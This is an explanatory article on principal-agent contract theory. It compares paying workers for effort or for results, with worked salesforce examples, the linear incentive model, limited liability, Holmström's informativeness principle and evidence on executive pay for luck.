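# Paying for Effort or for Results: Input-Based and Output-Based Incentive Contracts

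## The principal, the agent and what pay can depend on

The principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, who has their own interests and whose conduct the principal cannot fully observe. Examples include an employer and an employee, a client and a lawyer, and a company's board and its chief executive. Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies what the principal should promise to pay in such cases, and on what evidence. This includes whether to reward the agent's actions (inputs) or their results (outputs).

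The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), published for the economics prize that Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström shared that year, traces this worry to Adam Smith, who thought that sharecropping gave tenants too little reason to improve the land. James Mirrlees, Holmström and others developed formal models in the 1970s, and most later work starts from their setup.

A sales manager at a drug company cannot ride along with all her salespeople as they visit doctors and pharmacies. She could pay them for the visits they make or for the drugs that sell. *Do Activity-Based Incentive Plans Work?* (Rao, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2021) studies a real firm in this position, a large South Asian drug maker with about 412 salespeople in 305 territories. When the study began, the firm paid a salary plus a monthly bonus based on each territory's total sales. It also collected call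 reports, in which salespeople listed the doctors and pharmacies they had visited, but pay did not depend on these reports until the researchers' experiment.

Neither number accurately measures an individual's work. Doctors in that country typically prescribe by generic name, and the pharmacist may legally offer a chemically equivalent drug, so a good visit can lead to a sale for another company. Up to 11 salespeople shared a territory, and the firm split its sales equally among them, regardless of who had made them. The call reports cover individuals, but salespeople write their own and have an obvious temptation to exaggerate, which is why supervisors may correct the figures. A count of visits also doesn't measure their quality. Kim (2022), in *Essays on Sales Management*, points out that attitude and passion are very costly to observe, and that salespeople told to make more calls may make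 worse ones.

Most firms pay on sales anyway. *Incentivize Activity, Not Just Sales*, the Texas McCombs business school's account of the drug-company study, cites an American Management Association survey in which only 15% of companies gave bonuses for activities such as calling customers.

### The order of events

The order in which things happen matters a good deal in these models. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out the classic version in five steps, which look like this for the sales manager:

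1. The manager and the salesperson sign a contract that fixes in advance how pay will follow from some measure.
2. The salesperson chooses what to do, and the manager does not see the choice.
3. Things happen that he does not control: a clinic closes, or a rival cuts its price.
4. His action and these chance events together produce the result.
5. The manager pays him according to the contract.

Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, makes explicit that the agent can also turn the contract down at the start and work elsewhere.

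The second step causes the problem, which economists call hidden action, or moral hazard. The manager cannot tell whether a bad month came from idleness or bad luck. The models usually call the agent's choice "effort", but Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, warns against taking the word literally. The agent might be choosing which doctors to visit, or whether to read up on a drug before talking about it.

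Even if the manager sees the action, she may not be able to tie pay to it, because a contract needs terms that both sides can hold each other to. The Academy's paper mentions two further obstacles. The right action may be hard to describe in advance, and even if the parties describe it and the manager watches it happen, a court may be unable to establish what took place. In his MIT *Lecture Slides* (2016), Holmström calls a result "verifiable" if both parties observe it and could show it to a court, and he adds that two people can observe the same thing without being able to prove it. If the manager rides along one day and hears a lazy sales pitch, she and the salesperson both know it was lazy, but a clause about lazy pitches would be nearly impossible to enforce. Pay can therefore formally depend on only some of what the manager knows.

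### The two constraints

Whatever measure the manager picks, her contract must meet two conditions. The salesperson must be willing to sign it, and once he has signed, he must prefer the action she wants to every other action open to him.

Suppose the salesperson's week on the road ends either in one order, worth $2,000 to the firm, or in none. The chance of an order is 80% if he prepares his visits properly and 40% if he doesn't. He would pay $200 to avoid preparing, and a job elsewhere is worth $800 a week to him. For now, assume he is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about his average pay and not about how much it varies.

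Preparation adds $800 to the average value of the week, and $200 would compensate the salesperson for the trouble, so it is worthwhile. But on a flat salary of $1,000 he won't prepare, because he is paid the same either way. The firm then pays $1,000 for a week worth $800 on average.

Now suppose the manager adds a bonus for each order. Preparing raises his chance of earning it by 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $500 to make up for the $200 of trouble. At exactly $500 he is indifferent, and is usually assumed to do what the manager wants. He then earns an average bonus of $400 in a week when he prepares, less $200 of trouble. To accept the job he also needs a salary of $600, which brings his total to the $800 he could have elsewhere.

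In Holmström's notation, slightly rearranged, the condition for signing, which economists call the participation constraint, is

E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) ≥ U

and the condition for preferring the intended action, the incentive compatibility constraint, is

E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) ≥ E[u(s(x)) | e′] − c(e′), whatever other action e′ he might take.

Here x is the result, s(x) is the pay the contract sets for it, u is the value the agent puts on that pay, e is the action the principal wants, c(e) is the agent's disutility from that action, and U is the value of his best alternative. E is the expected value, given the action after the vertical bar.

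Because the agent can always walk away, the participation constraint requires the principal to pay him more for anything in the contract that he dislikes, whether extra work or extra worry. Holmström notes that the principal ultimately bears the burden. The principal in this model therefore has a selfish reason not to make the job needlessly unpleasant, and finding the best contract is in both parties' interest. Holmström adds that this need not hold in practice.

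### Inputs and outputs as matters of degree

Raith (2008), in *Specific knowledge and performance measurement*, describes an input measure as one related to the agent's actions and an output measure as one related to the principal's payoff. A measure can have each relation to a greater or lesser extent, so input and output are better seen as two ends of a spectrum than as separate categories.

A salesperson's week can supply many points along that line: the hours he spent on the road, the visits he made, the prescriptions doctors wrote afterwards, the packs pharmacies sold, the revenue and the profit. Whether one of these measures counts as an input or an output depends on which other measure it is compared with. The number of visits looks like an output next to hours, since he can spend a day driving around and see nobody, but it looks like an input next to revenue. If the firm's owners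 care about profit, revenue is itself only a step towards it, and a salesperson who can offer discounts may raise revenue without benefiting them.

Moving along the line changes two things together. Near the action end, little besides the agent's own conduct affects the measure, so his pay is steady, but the principal has to know which conduct is worth paying for. Near the payoff end she can know much less about how the work gets done, and in exchange chance has had more opportunities to interfere. (This is a tendency and not a law. Self-written call reports sit close to the action and are still open to padding.)

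### Two cases in which the choice is easy

The first best is the outcome the principal could reach if she could observe the agent's action and write it into the contract at no cost. In the example above, the agent prepares for the week and orders bring in $1,600 on average. It takes $1,000 to compensate the agent for the effort of preparing and the job given up elsewhere, which leaves $600 for the firm. Under the right conditions, the manager can reach this outcome by paying entirely for effort or entirely for results.

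At the input end, suppose she can watch the preparation for free, prove it if challenged, and be sure that preparation is what the job calls for. She then offers $1,000 for a prepared week and nothing for any other. The salesperson prepares and ends up with the same $800 he could have elsewhere, and the firm keeps its $600. The Academy's paper gives the general method, which is to widen the gap between the pay for the right action and the pay for any other until nobody would choose the other. Since his pay no longer varies with the orders, the firm bears all the risk. This is usually sensible, because a firm with hundreds of salespeople can average the good weeks against the bad. The input contract therefore remains the best one even when the salesperson hates risk.

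Eisenhardt (1985) argues in *Control* that when the principal can observe behaviour, she is buying behaviour and should pay for it directly. The principal still needs to know which behaviour to buy. This depends on the job's programmability, which is roughly how far someone can spell out the steps beforehand, and Eisenhardt recommends behaviour-based control for more programmable jobs. In a field study of how 54 stores paid their retail salespeople, programmability was strongly related to the type of pay, though this leaves open whether the stores chose well.

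Sometimes the manager does not need to monitor the agent. If luck plays no part in the result, she can infer the agent's action from it, and Holmström notes that a fixed wage paid only if he reaches the target is then enough. If luck does play a part, but some results are so poor that only slacking could have produced them, she can punish those results severely without putting an agent who does his job at risk.

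At the output end, suppose the manager sees only whether an order came in that week. She can still reach the first best by charging the salesperson a fixed fee, say $600 a week, and letting him keep the whole result. If he prepares, he makes $1,600 on average, which leaves him $800 after the $600 fee and $200 of trouble. If he coasts, he is left with $200. So he prepares, and the firm again gets $600 without checking on him. The Academy's paper calls this a franchise contract. Holmström describes it as renting the technology to the agent, and Gibbons as selling him the firm for a fee.

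Why go that far, when the $500 bonus also worked? Because the bonus worked only thanks to the manager's knowing the odds and the exact cost of the trouble, and to there being just two ways to spend the week. With many possible levels of effort, a salesperson who keeps only a quarter of each order's value stops well before the point at which more effort ceases to be worthwhile. One who keeps all of it weighs the full gain against the full trouble and stops in the right place, even if the manager has no idea where that is. Economists would say that the incentive strength, the change in pay for each unit of change in the measure, is now one dollar per dollar, where under a flat salary it is zero. (The manager still needs some idea of what the territory is worth, or she will set the wrong fee.)

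The conditions for this are demanding, though. The salesperson has to be risk-neutral, or close to it. He also needs money, because in one week out of five he will prepare properly, win no order and still owe $600. And the result he owns has to include everything the principal cares about. Gibbons admits that the classic model obscures this last assumption by using "output" to mean everything the principal values apart from the wages she pays. Real sales figures don't capture all of that. Kim notes that customers in long-term sales relationships often buy out of habit, so a visit this week may earn goodwill that leads to orders next year. Someone who rents the territory for a single week has little reason to care about those later orders.

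The choice between inputs and outputs becomes difficult when one of the assumptions behind these two cases fails. Sappington (1991), in *Incentives in Principal-Agent Relationships*, discusses the frictions at the heart of incentive problems, and Georgiadis sorts much of the later literature by which assumption it relaxes. If the salesperson dislikes uncertain pay, he will want a risk premium for accepting it, which makes ownership expensive. If he has no savings, or the law sets a minimum for his pay (economists call either one limited liability), he cannot cover the fee in a bad week. If the sales figures leave out things the firm values, ownership of them rewards the wrong work. The input contract is harder to write if the manager gets only an imperfect signal of what he did, because she must then decide which signals to include. If he knows better than she does which doctors are worth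 visiting, which economists call specific knowledge, a fixed list of visits wastes that knowledge. Both contracts also assume that she can bind herself, before the work starts, to pay what she promised once she has seen the result.

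## The cost of making an agent bear risk

Under the $600 franchise, a salesperson who prepares properly makes $1,400 a week four weeks out of five and loses $600 in the fifth. He averages $1,000 a week, which is also what the firm would pay him for a prepared week if it could check his preparation. Most people would prefer the steady $1,000. If he does too, he will turn the franchise down until the firm cuts the fee, and the cut he needs is his risk premium. The firm could also shrink the premium by making his pay depend less on the orders, but that would give him less reason to prepare. Contract theory has a standard model for finding the best compromise, which can be solved in a few lines.

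### One task and one measure

The agent chooses an amount of effort e, and each unit of it adds one unit to what the principal gets. She does not see e. She sees a measure of it:

measure = e + noise

The noise averages zero, follows the bell-shaped normal distribution and has variance s. (In the previous section s(x) was the pay schedule; from here on, s is the variance of the noise.) The contract is a straight line:

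pay = a + b × measure

Here a is a salary and b is the incentive strength. Effort e costs the agent c·e²/2, so each unit is harder than the last, and a larger c makes the difficulty grow faster. The principal is risk-neutral and cares only about the average of e minus pay.

That leaves the price of risk. The model assumes that an amount of money w, net of the cost of effort, gives the agent utility −exp(−r·w), where r measures how much he dislikes risk. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, works out what follows if w is normally distributed with mean m and variance v. The average utility is −exp(−r·m + r²·v/2), and a certain payment of m − r·v/2 would give the agent exactly the same. He therefore treats variable pay as if it were worth r·v/2 less than its average. Scaling the noise by b multiplies its variance by b², so

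risk premium = r·b²·s/2

and the whole contract is worth this much to him:

a + b·e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·s/2

One more unit of effort earns the agent b and costs him c·e, so he chooses e = b/c, where the two are equal. His choice doesn't depend on r or s, because the noise is equally large however hard he works.

The salary a affects neither effort nor risk. It only moves money between the two sides, and the principal sets it just high enough for the agent to sign. She thus ends up paying for his effort and for his risk premium, and does best by choosing the b that leaves the most after subtracting both. If the agent's best alternative is worth zero, what is left is

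surplus = e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·s/2 = b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²·s/2

Raising b slightly adds value at the rate 1/c and adds costs at the rate b/c + r·b·s. These are equal at

b = 1/(1 + r·c·s)

and putting this strength back into the surplus gives

surplus = 1/(2c(1 + r·c·s))

If the principal could contract on effort, she would ask for the first-best level, e = 1/c, and earn a profit of 1/(2c). Stole points out that effort and profit under the best linear contract are both the fraction b of their first-best levels. If the best strength is one third, for example, effort and profit are each a third of what they would be in the first-best case.

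The best strength depends on the three parameters only through their product, so doubling the noise has the same effect as doubling the agent's dislike of risk. Holmström explains the role of c by noting that effort rises by 1/c when b rises by one unit. An agent with a small c therefore responds strongly to incentives, and it is worth giving him more of them.

### The same agent under two measures

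An agent with c = 1 and r = 2 supplies one unit of effort at the first best. That effort is worth 1 and costs him 0.5, so the surplus is 0.5.

Suppose the principal can pay the agent based on either an output measure with noise of variance 1 or an input measure with noise of variance 0.25. For the drug company's sales manager, the output measure might be a share of the territory's sales, and the input measure might be a count of visits that a supervisor has checked. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not come from the firm. The best incentive strength is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3 for the output measure and 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3 for the input measure.

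| Contract | Strength b | Effort | Value of effort minus its cost | Risk premium | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best | – | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Input measure, s = 0.25 | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Output measure, s = 1 | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| Output measure at full strength | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | −0.500 |

The output contract falls short of the first best by 0.333. The risk premium accounts for 0.111 of this. The other 0.222 is lost because the agent keeps only a third of the value of his work, so he leaves undone some work that would have been worth more than it cost. The input contract falls short by 0.167, with the same risk premium and a loss of 0.056 from work not done.

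With these numbers the two risk premiums happen to be equal, but the principal gets twice the effort with the less noisy measure.

The risk premium is a net loss, because the principal pays it but the agent is no better off: it only compensates the agent for bearing risk. In the short textbook chapter *Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, Di Tillio stresses that this loss occurs even when the firm hires the agent.

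Some lost effort is worth accepting because a lower b reduces the risk premium. At b = 1, the last bit of effort is worth almost exactly what it costs, so lowering b slightly does hardly any harm, while the risk premium falls quickly. Near b = 0, the first bit of effort is nearly all gain, and the premium, which grows with the square of b, is still tiny, so raising b is worthwhile. The best value of b therefore always lies between zero and one.

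If the manager tied pay to sales at the input contract's strength of 2/3, the agent would work twice as hard as under the best sales contract, but the risk premium of 0.444 would cancel the entire gain. At full strength, which amounts to selling him the territory, the risk premium would exceed the gain.

In this example, the manager would therefore pay up to 0.167 to replace the sales measure with the more precise measure, checked visits. This assumes that both measures track the same single kind of effort and differ only in how noisy they are, so the model does not cover a salesperson who makes the visits but neglects other work.

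### Why a straight line?

The model assumes that pay rises in a straight line with the measure, but when the agent chooses effort only once, the principal could do far better with a different contract. Mirrlees showed this in the 1970s with the same setup of effort plus normal noise. In the example with s = 1, a measure below −1 is seven times as likely from an agent who did nothing as from one who supplied the first-best effort, and a measure below −3 is more than forty times as likely. Very bad results are strong evidence of idleness, and hard-working agents almost never produce them. So the principal can pay a fixed wage and threaten a terrible penalty for results below a very low cutoff. By lowering the cutoff and raising the penalty together, she can get as close to the first best as she likes.

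Nobody runs a sales force this way. *Microeconomics 2* (2012), lecture notes from the Toulouse School of Economics, gives two reasons. The scheme relies on knowing the exact probability of very rare events, and no agent can pay a fine of, say, 500 million euros. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, but he didn't want to fall back on linear contracts just because they are simple and common, so he looked for what was wrong with the assumptions.

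Holmström and Paul Milgrom concluded that the agent in Mirrlees's model has too little freedom. The agent acts once, before knowing anything about how things are going, whereas a real salesperson can watch his figures through the month. Georgiadis describes a salesperson who is paid a lump sum for passing a quota. Once he has passed it, he has no reason to keep working, and if he sees that he will miss it, he gives up. Holmström adds that in either position he may push orders into the next month to get a head start. Under a linear contract, the next sale pays the same whatever has happened so far, so he gains nothing by timing his effort or his orders.

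Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, turned this into a theorem. In the simplest version, the agent makes one sale or none in each of many periods, choosing his effort each time knowing what has happened so far. The principal pays him at the end under any scheme she likes, including one that depends on the order of the sales. The best scheme is a base amount plus a fixed bonus per sale, and the agent works equally hard throughout. As the periods become very short, the problem becomes the one solved above, in which the agent chooses his effort once and the principal must use a linear contract.

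The theorem needs strong assumptions, which Edmans and Gabaix list in *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts* as exponential utility, a cost of effort that is equivalent to money, normal noise and continuous time. Exponential utility matters most for the proof. It means that a person's wealth has no effect on how much risk he will take, so a good first week doesn't change how the agent responds to incentives in the second, and every period poses the same problem. In reality, people with savings probably worry less about a bad month than people without. Stole warns that the result fails if the agent has to choose all his actions at the start, and Mirrlees's penalties then work again. Stole also warns that the theorem in general gives pay that is linear in the number of times each kind of event occurs. This isn't always the same as pay that is linear in profit, though applied economists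 often read it that way. For example, three sales of 50 need not earn the agent the same pay as one sale of 150 and two failures.

Others have since derived linear contracts from different assumptions. Georgiadis cites work by Gabriel Carroll in which the principal knows only some of the actions open to the agent, and a linear contract gives her the best payoff she can guarantee whatever the other actions may be. The case for linear pay thus seems to hold beyond the particular assumptions of the 1987 proof, though the exact formula for b still depends on them.

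### When the agent does not mind risk

When r is zero, the noise drops out of the formula. The best incentive strength is then 1 under either measure, the surplus is 0.5, and the manager has no reason to spend anything on checking visits.

Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, proved this without assuming linear pay or normal noise. Their proof starts with any contract, even one that rewards effort the principal can see perfectly, and uses k for the average amount she keeps under it. It then replaces that contract with one under which the agent pays her k and keeps the whole result. She is no worse off, because she gets k for certain. The agent can carry on exactly as before for the same average pay, and he will do something else only if he prefers to, so the new contract is at least as good for both of them even though his pay no longer depends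 directly on effort.

In this kind of model, observing the agent's work helps only by letting the principal take risk off someone who dislikes it. Harris and Raviv also showed that if the agent is risk-averse and the principal cannot observe the chance events directly, both sides can do better under a contract that depends on his action as well as on the result. If she can observe the chance events, she can work out his action from the result and doesn't need monitoring. Imperfect monitoring can still help. Under some conditions on its errors, they found that a contract with two branches, which gives the agent his normal pay if the check finds his work acceptable and a lower fixed amount if it doesn't, improves on any smooth contract. They offer this as an explanation of why the threat of dismissal is so common.

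### A floor under pay

Harris and Raviv's replacement contract requires the agent to pay k however bad the outcome. Sappington objected in *Limited Liability Contracts* that this assumes some institution can enforce the contract after a disaster. Bankruptcy law, minimum wages and lack of savings all limit what the agent can be made to pay. When his pay cannot fall below a minimum, output contracts become costly again even if he is indifferent to risk.

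In the example of the salesperson's week on the road, he has an 80% chance of winning a $2,000 order if he prepares and a 40% chance if he doesn't. Preparing is as unpleasant to him as losing $200, and he could earn $800 elsewhere. He is risk-neutral. With no minimum on his pay, the manager paid him a $600 salary and a $500 bonus per order, and the firm kept $600 on average. Now suppose the manager must pay him at least $800 every week.

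The bonus still has to be $500, but the salary has to rise to $800. If he prepares, he now earns $1,200 on average, or $1,000 after his trouble, which is $200 more than he needs to take the job. The firm's share falls from $600 to $400. Economists call the extra $200 a rent. *Microeconomics 2* gives a formula for it, which in this case reads

rent = (chance of success without effort) × (cost of effort) / (gain in the chance of success) = 0.4 × $200 / 0.4 = $200

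The rent also equals his expected bonus from coasting, a 40% chance of $500. Without a floor, the manager can take that money back by lowering the salary. A floor prevents this, so she has to make preparing at least as attractive as coasting and sometimes getting the bonus anyway.

An input contract avoids the problem. If the manager can check the preparation, she pays $1,000 for a prepared week and the $800 minimum for an unprepared week, and the firm keeps its $600. Checking is therefore worth up to $200 a week to her, even though the salesperson does not mind risk.

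Noise again makes the problem worse. If a salesperson who coasts wins an order 60% of the time, preparing raises the chance by only 20 percentage points, and the bonus has to be $1,000 to get him to prepare. His rent is then $600. He earns $1,600 on average, which equals the average revenue from the orders, although preparing still adds $400 of value for $200 of effort.

Unlike a risk premium, a rent makes somebody better off. In the original version of the example, the salesperson gains exactly what the firm loses, so the total is unchanged. The waste comes from what the firm does to avoid paying the rent. Suppose an order is worth only $1,400. Hiring him and having him prepare would still create a surplus of $120 a week, but with the floor the firm would take in $1,120 and pay out $1,200. It would lose even more by paying him $800 to work without preparing, so it doesn't hire him and the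 $120 surplus is lost.

If effort can vary by degrees, the principal usually reduces it instead. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016), in *Moral Hazard*, work through a case in which the agent's effort equals the chance of success. If success is worth 1, effort costs e²/2, pay cannot fall below zero and the agent has no better job to go to, the first-best surplus is again 0.5. The principal offers a bonus of half the value of success and gets half the first-best effort. She keeps 0.25, the agent gets a rent of 0.125, and the remaining 0.125 is lost. A larger bonus would buy more effort, but she would pay the increase on every success, including those she would have had anyway.

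In Sappington's own model, the agent learns how productive he is after signing the contract but before starting work. In the numerical example, poor and good conditions are equally likely, with efficient outputs of 0.5 and 2. If the contract can never leave the agent worse off than if he hadn't signed, the principal does best to ask for only 2/7 in the poor condition. The agent then gains less by pretending that a good condition is poor, so she can pay him less for the full output of 2 (about 1.06 instead of 1.19). Here too, the principal gives up some worthwhile output to reduce the agent's rent.

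### Noise and the strength of output pay

The linear model predicts that pay should depend less on output when the output measure is noisier, which economists can test with data. With c = 1 and r = 2, raising the variance of the noise from 1 to 4 cuts the best incentive strength from 1/3 to 1/9.

The prediction depends on risk being the main cost of incentives. Budde and Kräkel, in *Limited Liability and the Risk-Incentive Relationship*, show that it can reverse if the agent is both risk-averse and protected by a floor on pay. In their example, high effort raises the chance of a good signal from 25% to 75%, and the principal pays a bonus of 4 to induce it. If errors flip the signal 5% of the time, high effort makes less difference to the agent's chance of a bonus, so the principal has to raise the bonus to about 4.9 to keep him working hard. She finds this worthwhile up to an error rate of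 about 8%, so within that range more noise goes with stronger incentives. Above that rate, she gives up on high effort. Budde and Kräkel offer this as one explanation for why some field studies, including studies of sharecropping, fail to find the textbook pattern.

In the basic model, a salesperson's pay should depend less on sales when sales are a noisier measure of his effort. It should depend less on them if his sales are pooled with those of ten colleagues than if he has a territory to himself, and less if his customers' orders swing widely for reasons he cannot control. If the noise is bad enough, sales should hardly affect his pay.

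## Which measures belong in a contract: the informativeness principle

The sales manager has so far had to choose between paying for sales and paying for checked visits, but nothing stops her from paying for both. Take the agent from the previous section (c = 1, r = 2), and let each measure equal his effort plus an independent error, with variance 1 for sales and 0.25 for visits. She can blend the two into one index, giving a weight of q to sales and 1 − q to visits. The index still rises by one unit for each unit of effort, and the variance of its noise is

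q²·1 + (1 − q)²·0.25

This is smallest at q = 1/5, where it equals 0.2. Visits are four times as precise as sales, so they get four times the weight.

| Contract | Noise variance | Strength and effort | Risk premium | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales only | 1 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| Visits only | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| 1/5 sales, 4/5 visits | 0.2 | 0.714 | 0.102 | 0.357 |

Sales are a poor measure compared with visits, but adding them to the contract still raises the surplus by 0.024. The errors in the two measures are unrelated, so they partly cancel, and the manager can offer stronger incentives while the agent bears less risk. The agent's pay rises by about 0.57 for each unit of visits and 0.14 for each unit of sales.

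### Holmström's theorem

The general version of this result is the informativeness principle. Holmström, in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), started from a contract that ties pay to a result x and looked for the conditions under which the principal should also use another signal, y, that both sides can see. He calls y valuable if some contract on x and y together makes both the principal and the agent strictly better off than the best contract on x alone. He proved that y is worthless if, and only if, the probability of seeing x and y together when the agent supplies effort e splits into two factors:

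f(x, y | e) = g(x, y) · h(x, e)

Effort appears only in the second factor and y only in the first. So x alone contains all the information about effort that x and y contain together, and statisticians call x a sufficient statistic for effort. An extra signal is valuable exactly when it adds information about the agent's effort, given the signals already in the contract.

*Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship* (Shavell, 1979) compares the best fees for an agent when the principal knows only the outcome with the best fees when she also has imperfect information about his activity. Holmström credits Shavell with an independent proof that informative signals have value.

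*Module 3*, Jiang's lecture notes from Duke University, gives a simple example of a worthless signal, y = x + noise. A supervisor who rates salespeople by looking up their sales figures produces such a signal. The rating rises with effort only because sales do, and basing pay on it would add the supervisor's whims to the salesperson's risk.

The same test determines when a contract that already pays for inputs should also pay for output. If the manager could measure effort exactly, she would learn only about luck from sales and should drop them from the contract. If she measures effort with any error, sales keep some weight. With an error variance of 0.01 instead of 0.25, that weight would be only about 1% of the total. Output pay should therefore shrink as input measures improve. In practice, it often survives alongside good input measures, which Raith attributes to agents knowing things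 that principals don't.

### How the best pay follows the evidence

In the simplest case the agent either does what the principal wants or slacks. Holmström writes the best contract for this case as

1/u′(pay) = λ + μ·(1 − f_L/f_H)

On the left, u′(pay) is how much the agent's utility rises with one more dollar at that level of pay, so 1/u′(pay) is the principal's cost of raising the agent's utility by one unit. For a risk-averse agent, this cost rises with pay, so a larger right-hand side means higher pay.

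On the right, λ comes from the participation constraint. With λ alone, pay would be the same after every result, and the principal would fully insure the agent. The second term makes pay depend on the result, which gives the agent a reason to work. In that term, μ measures how hard the incentive constraint is to meet, and it rises as slacking becomes more tempting. In the bracket, f_H is the probability of the result if the agent does as the principal wants, and f_L is its probability if he slacks. The bracket is positive when the result is more likely if he works, negative when it is more likely if he slacks, and zero when the result is no evidence either way.

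A salesperson wins an order in 80% of weeks if he prepares and 40% if he coasts. The bracket is one minus the probability of the result if he coasts divided by its probability if he prepares. It equals 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 after an order and 1 − 0.6/0.2 = −2 after a week without one. An order is mild evidence that he prepared, since he often wins one when he coasts, but a week without an order is three times as likely if he coasts.

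Suppose a supervisor also listens to one of his visits and rates it good or poor. The rating is good 90% of the time if he prepared and 50% of the time if he didn't, whether or not he gets the order.

| Week | Chance if he prepares | Chance if he coasts | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, good rating | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Order, poor rating | 0.08 | 0.20 | −1.5 |
| No order, good rating | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.67 |
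| No order, poor rating | 0.02 | 0.30 | −14 |

With a good rating, a lost order now counts against him only a third as much as before. An order with a poor rating puts him below the base wage. (The value of μ changes as well, because better evidence makes the incentive constraint cheaper to meet.)

Holmström finds it surprising that the best contract looks like an exercise in statistics. The principal designed the contract to make the agent prepare and knows that he will, so she learns nothing about his effort from the results. The results still matter because she sets the pay before he acts. A dollar promised for a result that is equally likely whether he prepares or coasts makes both choices more attractive by the same amount. Only pay tied to results whose likelihood depends on his choice gives him a reason to prepare.

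The informativeness principle also implies that the best pay can fall as output rises. Suppose a drug sells moderately in ordinary months and very well during an epidemic, and effort lifts sales a little in both. Sales near the top of the ordinary range suggest hard work, while somewhat higher sales, at the bottom of the epidemic range, suggest that the salesperson coasted through an epidemic. If the manager sees only total sales, the best contract pays the salesperson more for the lower figure.

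The same logic applies to insurance. If a homeowner's locks affect the chance of a burglary but not how much the burglars take, the size of the loss adds no evidence about the locks beyond the fact that a burglary happened. Holmström concludes that the homeowner should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should pay the rest.

### Why even a very noisy signal helps

Suppose first that y adds no information about effort beyond x, but the contract still makes the agent's pay vary with y for a given x. For each x, the principal can replace the varying pay with a certain payment that the agent values equally. Effort doesn't affect y once x is known, so his incentive to work doesn't change. Because he dislikes risk, the certain payment costs her less on average.

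If y does add information, the principal can improve on the best contract based on x alone. At some result x, certain values of y are relatively more likely when the agent works harder. The principal can raise pay slightly for those values and lower it slightly for the others, keeping average pay at x the same. This gives the agent a small fair bet, which strengthens the incentive to work but adds a risk premium. As the stake shrinks, the added incentive shrinks in proportion and the risk premium shrinks with the square, so for a small enough stake the incentive is worth more than the premium. The principal can then use the extra incentive to reduce risk elsewhere in the contract.

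That is why noise alone never disqualifies a measure, although it can make the measure nearly worthless. Adding a signal with an error variance of 100 to the visits contract raises the surplus from 0.3333 to 0.3336. The theorem assumes that the signal is free, and any appreciable cost of collecting this one would exceed that gain.

Holmström suggests ways to save on that cost. The principal can investigate only when the result is bad, or at random, and the occasional signal is still informative. Even rare checks are enough if they are very precise and the penalty for failing one can be very large. He also shows that sorting a signal into just two classes, such as good and poor, already improves the contract, and he offers this as a possible reason why such clauses are common.

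In this theory, more information never hurts the principal, because she can always leave a signal out of the contract. This no longer holds if she cannot commit to ignoring what she sees.

### Filtering out luck

A signal can be informative even if the agent's actions don't affect it, as long as it reveals something about the noise in the performance measure.

Suppose three quarters of the noise in sales comes from shocks that hit the whole industry, with a variance of 0.75, and the rest is the salesperson's own luck, with a variance of 0.25. An index of industry sales that captures the shocks exactly contains no information about his effort. But by subtracting it from his sales, the manager cuts the variance from 1 to 0.25, and the surplus from sales pay doubles from 0.167 to 0.333. If the index has an error of variance 0.25, she should subtract only three quarters of it, which leaves a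 variance of about 0.44 and a surplus of 0.267.

If the index removes the shocks completely, sales become as precise a measure as visits. The two should then get equal weight, instead of 1/5 for sales and 4/5 for visits, and the surplus rises to 0.4. The right weight on output therefore depends on what else the principal knows about the circumstances.

Holmström illustrates the point with a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. The machine can also break down because of a part he doesn't control. If his own part fails earlier than it should have, that counts against him. If the other part fails, he gets credit for the hours the machine ran until then, and the breakdown itself doesn't count. Holmström argues that farm workers, likewise, should not bear the loss when a natural disaster destroys the crop, beyond the share of risk they would carry anyway.

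Judging one salesperson by how the others did, which economists call relative performance evaluation, seems to break accountants' rule that people should answer only for what they control. Holmström thinks the rule needs a better interpretation, because sales already depend on things the salesperson doesn't control, and any measure correlated with those things helps to remove their effect.

### Do companies pay their executives for luck?

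Chief executives' pay is a natural test of the principle, since a company's share price moves with the market and its industry, and anyone can look up both. In 2001 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, which examined changes in performance that executives had not caused, such as those due to the oil price. They found that pay responded as much to a dollar of luck as to a dollar of performance in general, and that better-governed firms paid less for luck. This is consistent with some executives having captured the boards that set their pay.

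Later studies also reported that executives' pay rises more with good luck than it falls with bad luck. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, doubt this. Using data on the chief executives of large US companies from 1992 to 2014, they estimated how each company's monthly return moved with its industry and the market. They counted the part explained by those movements as luck and the rest as skill, then tested whether pay reacted differently to good and bad luck. A study like this involves at least 17 choices, such as which companies count as peers and whether to measure pay in dollars or logarithms, so they ran more than 200 versions. Fewer than 3% showed a statistically significant asymmetry of the kind reported earlier. They could reproduce the original finding with the original method, but it disappeared in data from 2002–2014 and after even small changes to the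 method.

This removes one piece of evidence that executives rig their pay, but pay that rises and falls equally with luck still exposes them to unnecessary risk, at least in the basic model.

But boards might have good reasons. Holmström warns that comparing people who work together can damage cooperation or lead them to collude. He also would not fully remove the oil price from an oil executive's pay, because she decides how much to invest and should take the price into account. *There is value in collaboration*, an article from the European Corporate Governance Institute, describes pay relative to competitors as a tax on working with them, because if a joint project helps both firms equally, the executive's relative performance doesn't improve and she earns nothing extra. Paul Oyer has suggested that a boom raises what the executive could earn elsewhere, so a firm that wants to keep her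 has to pay more.

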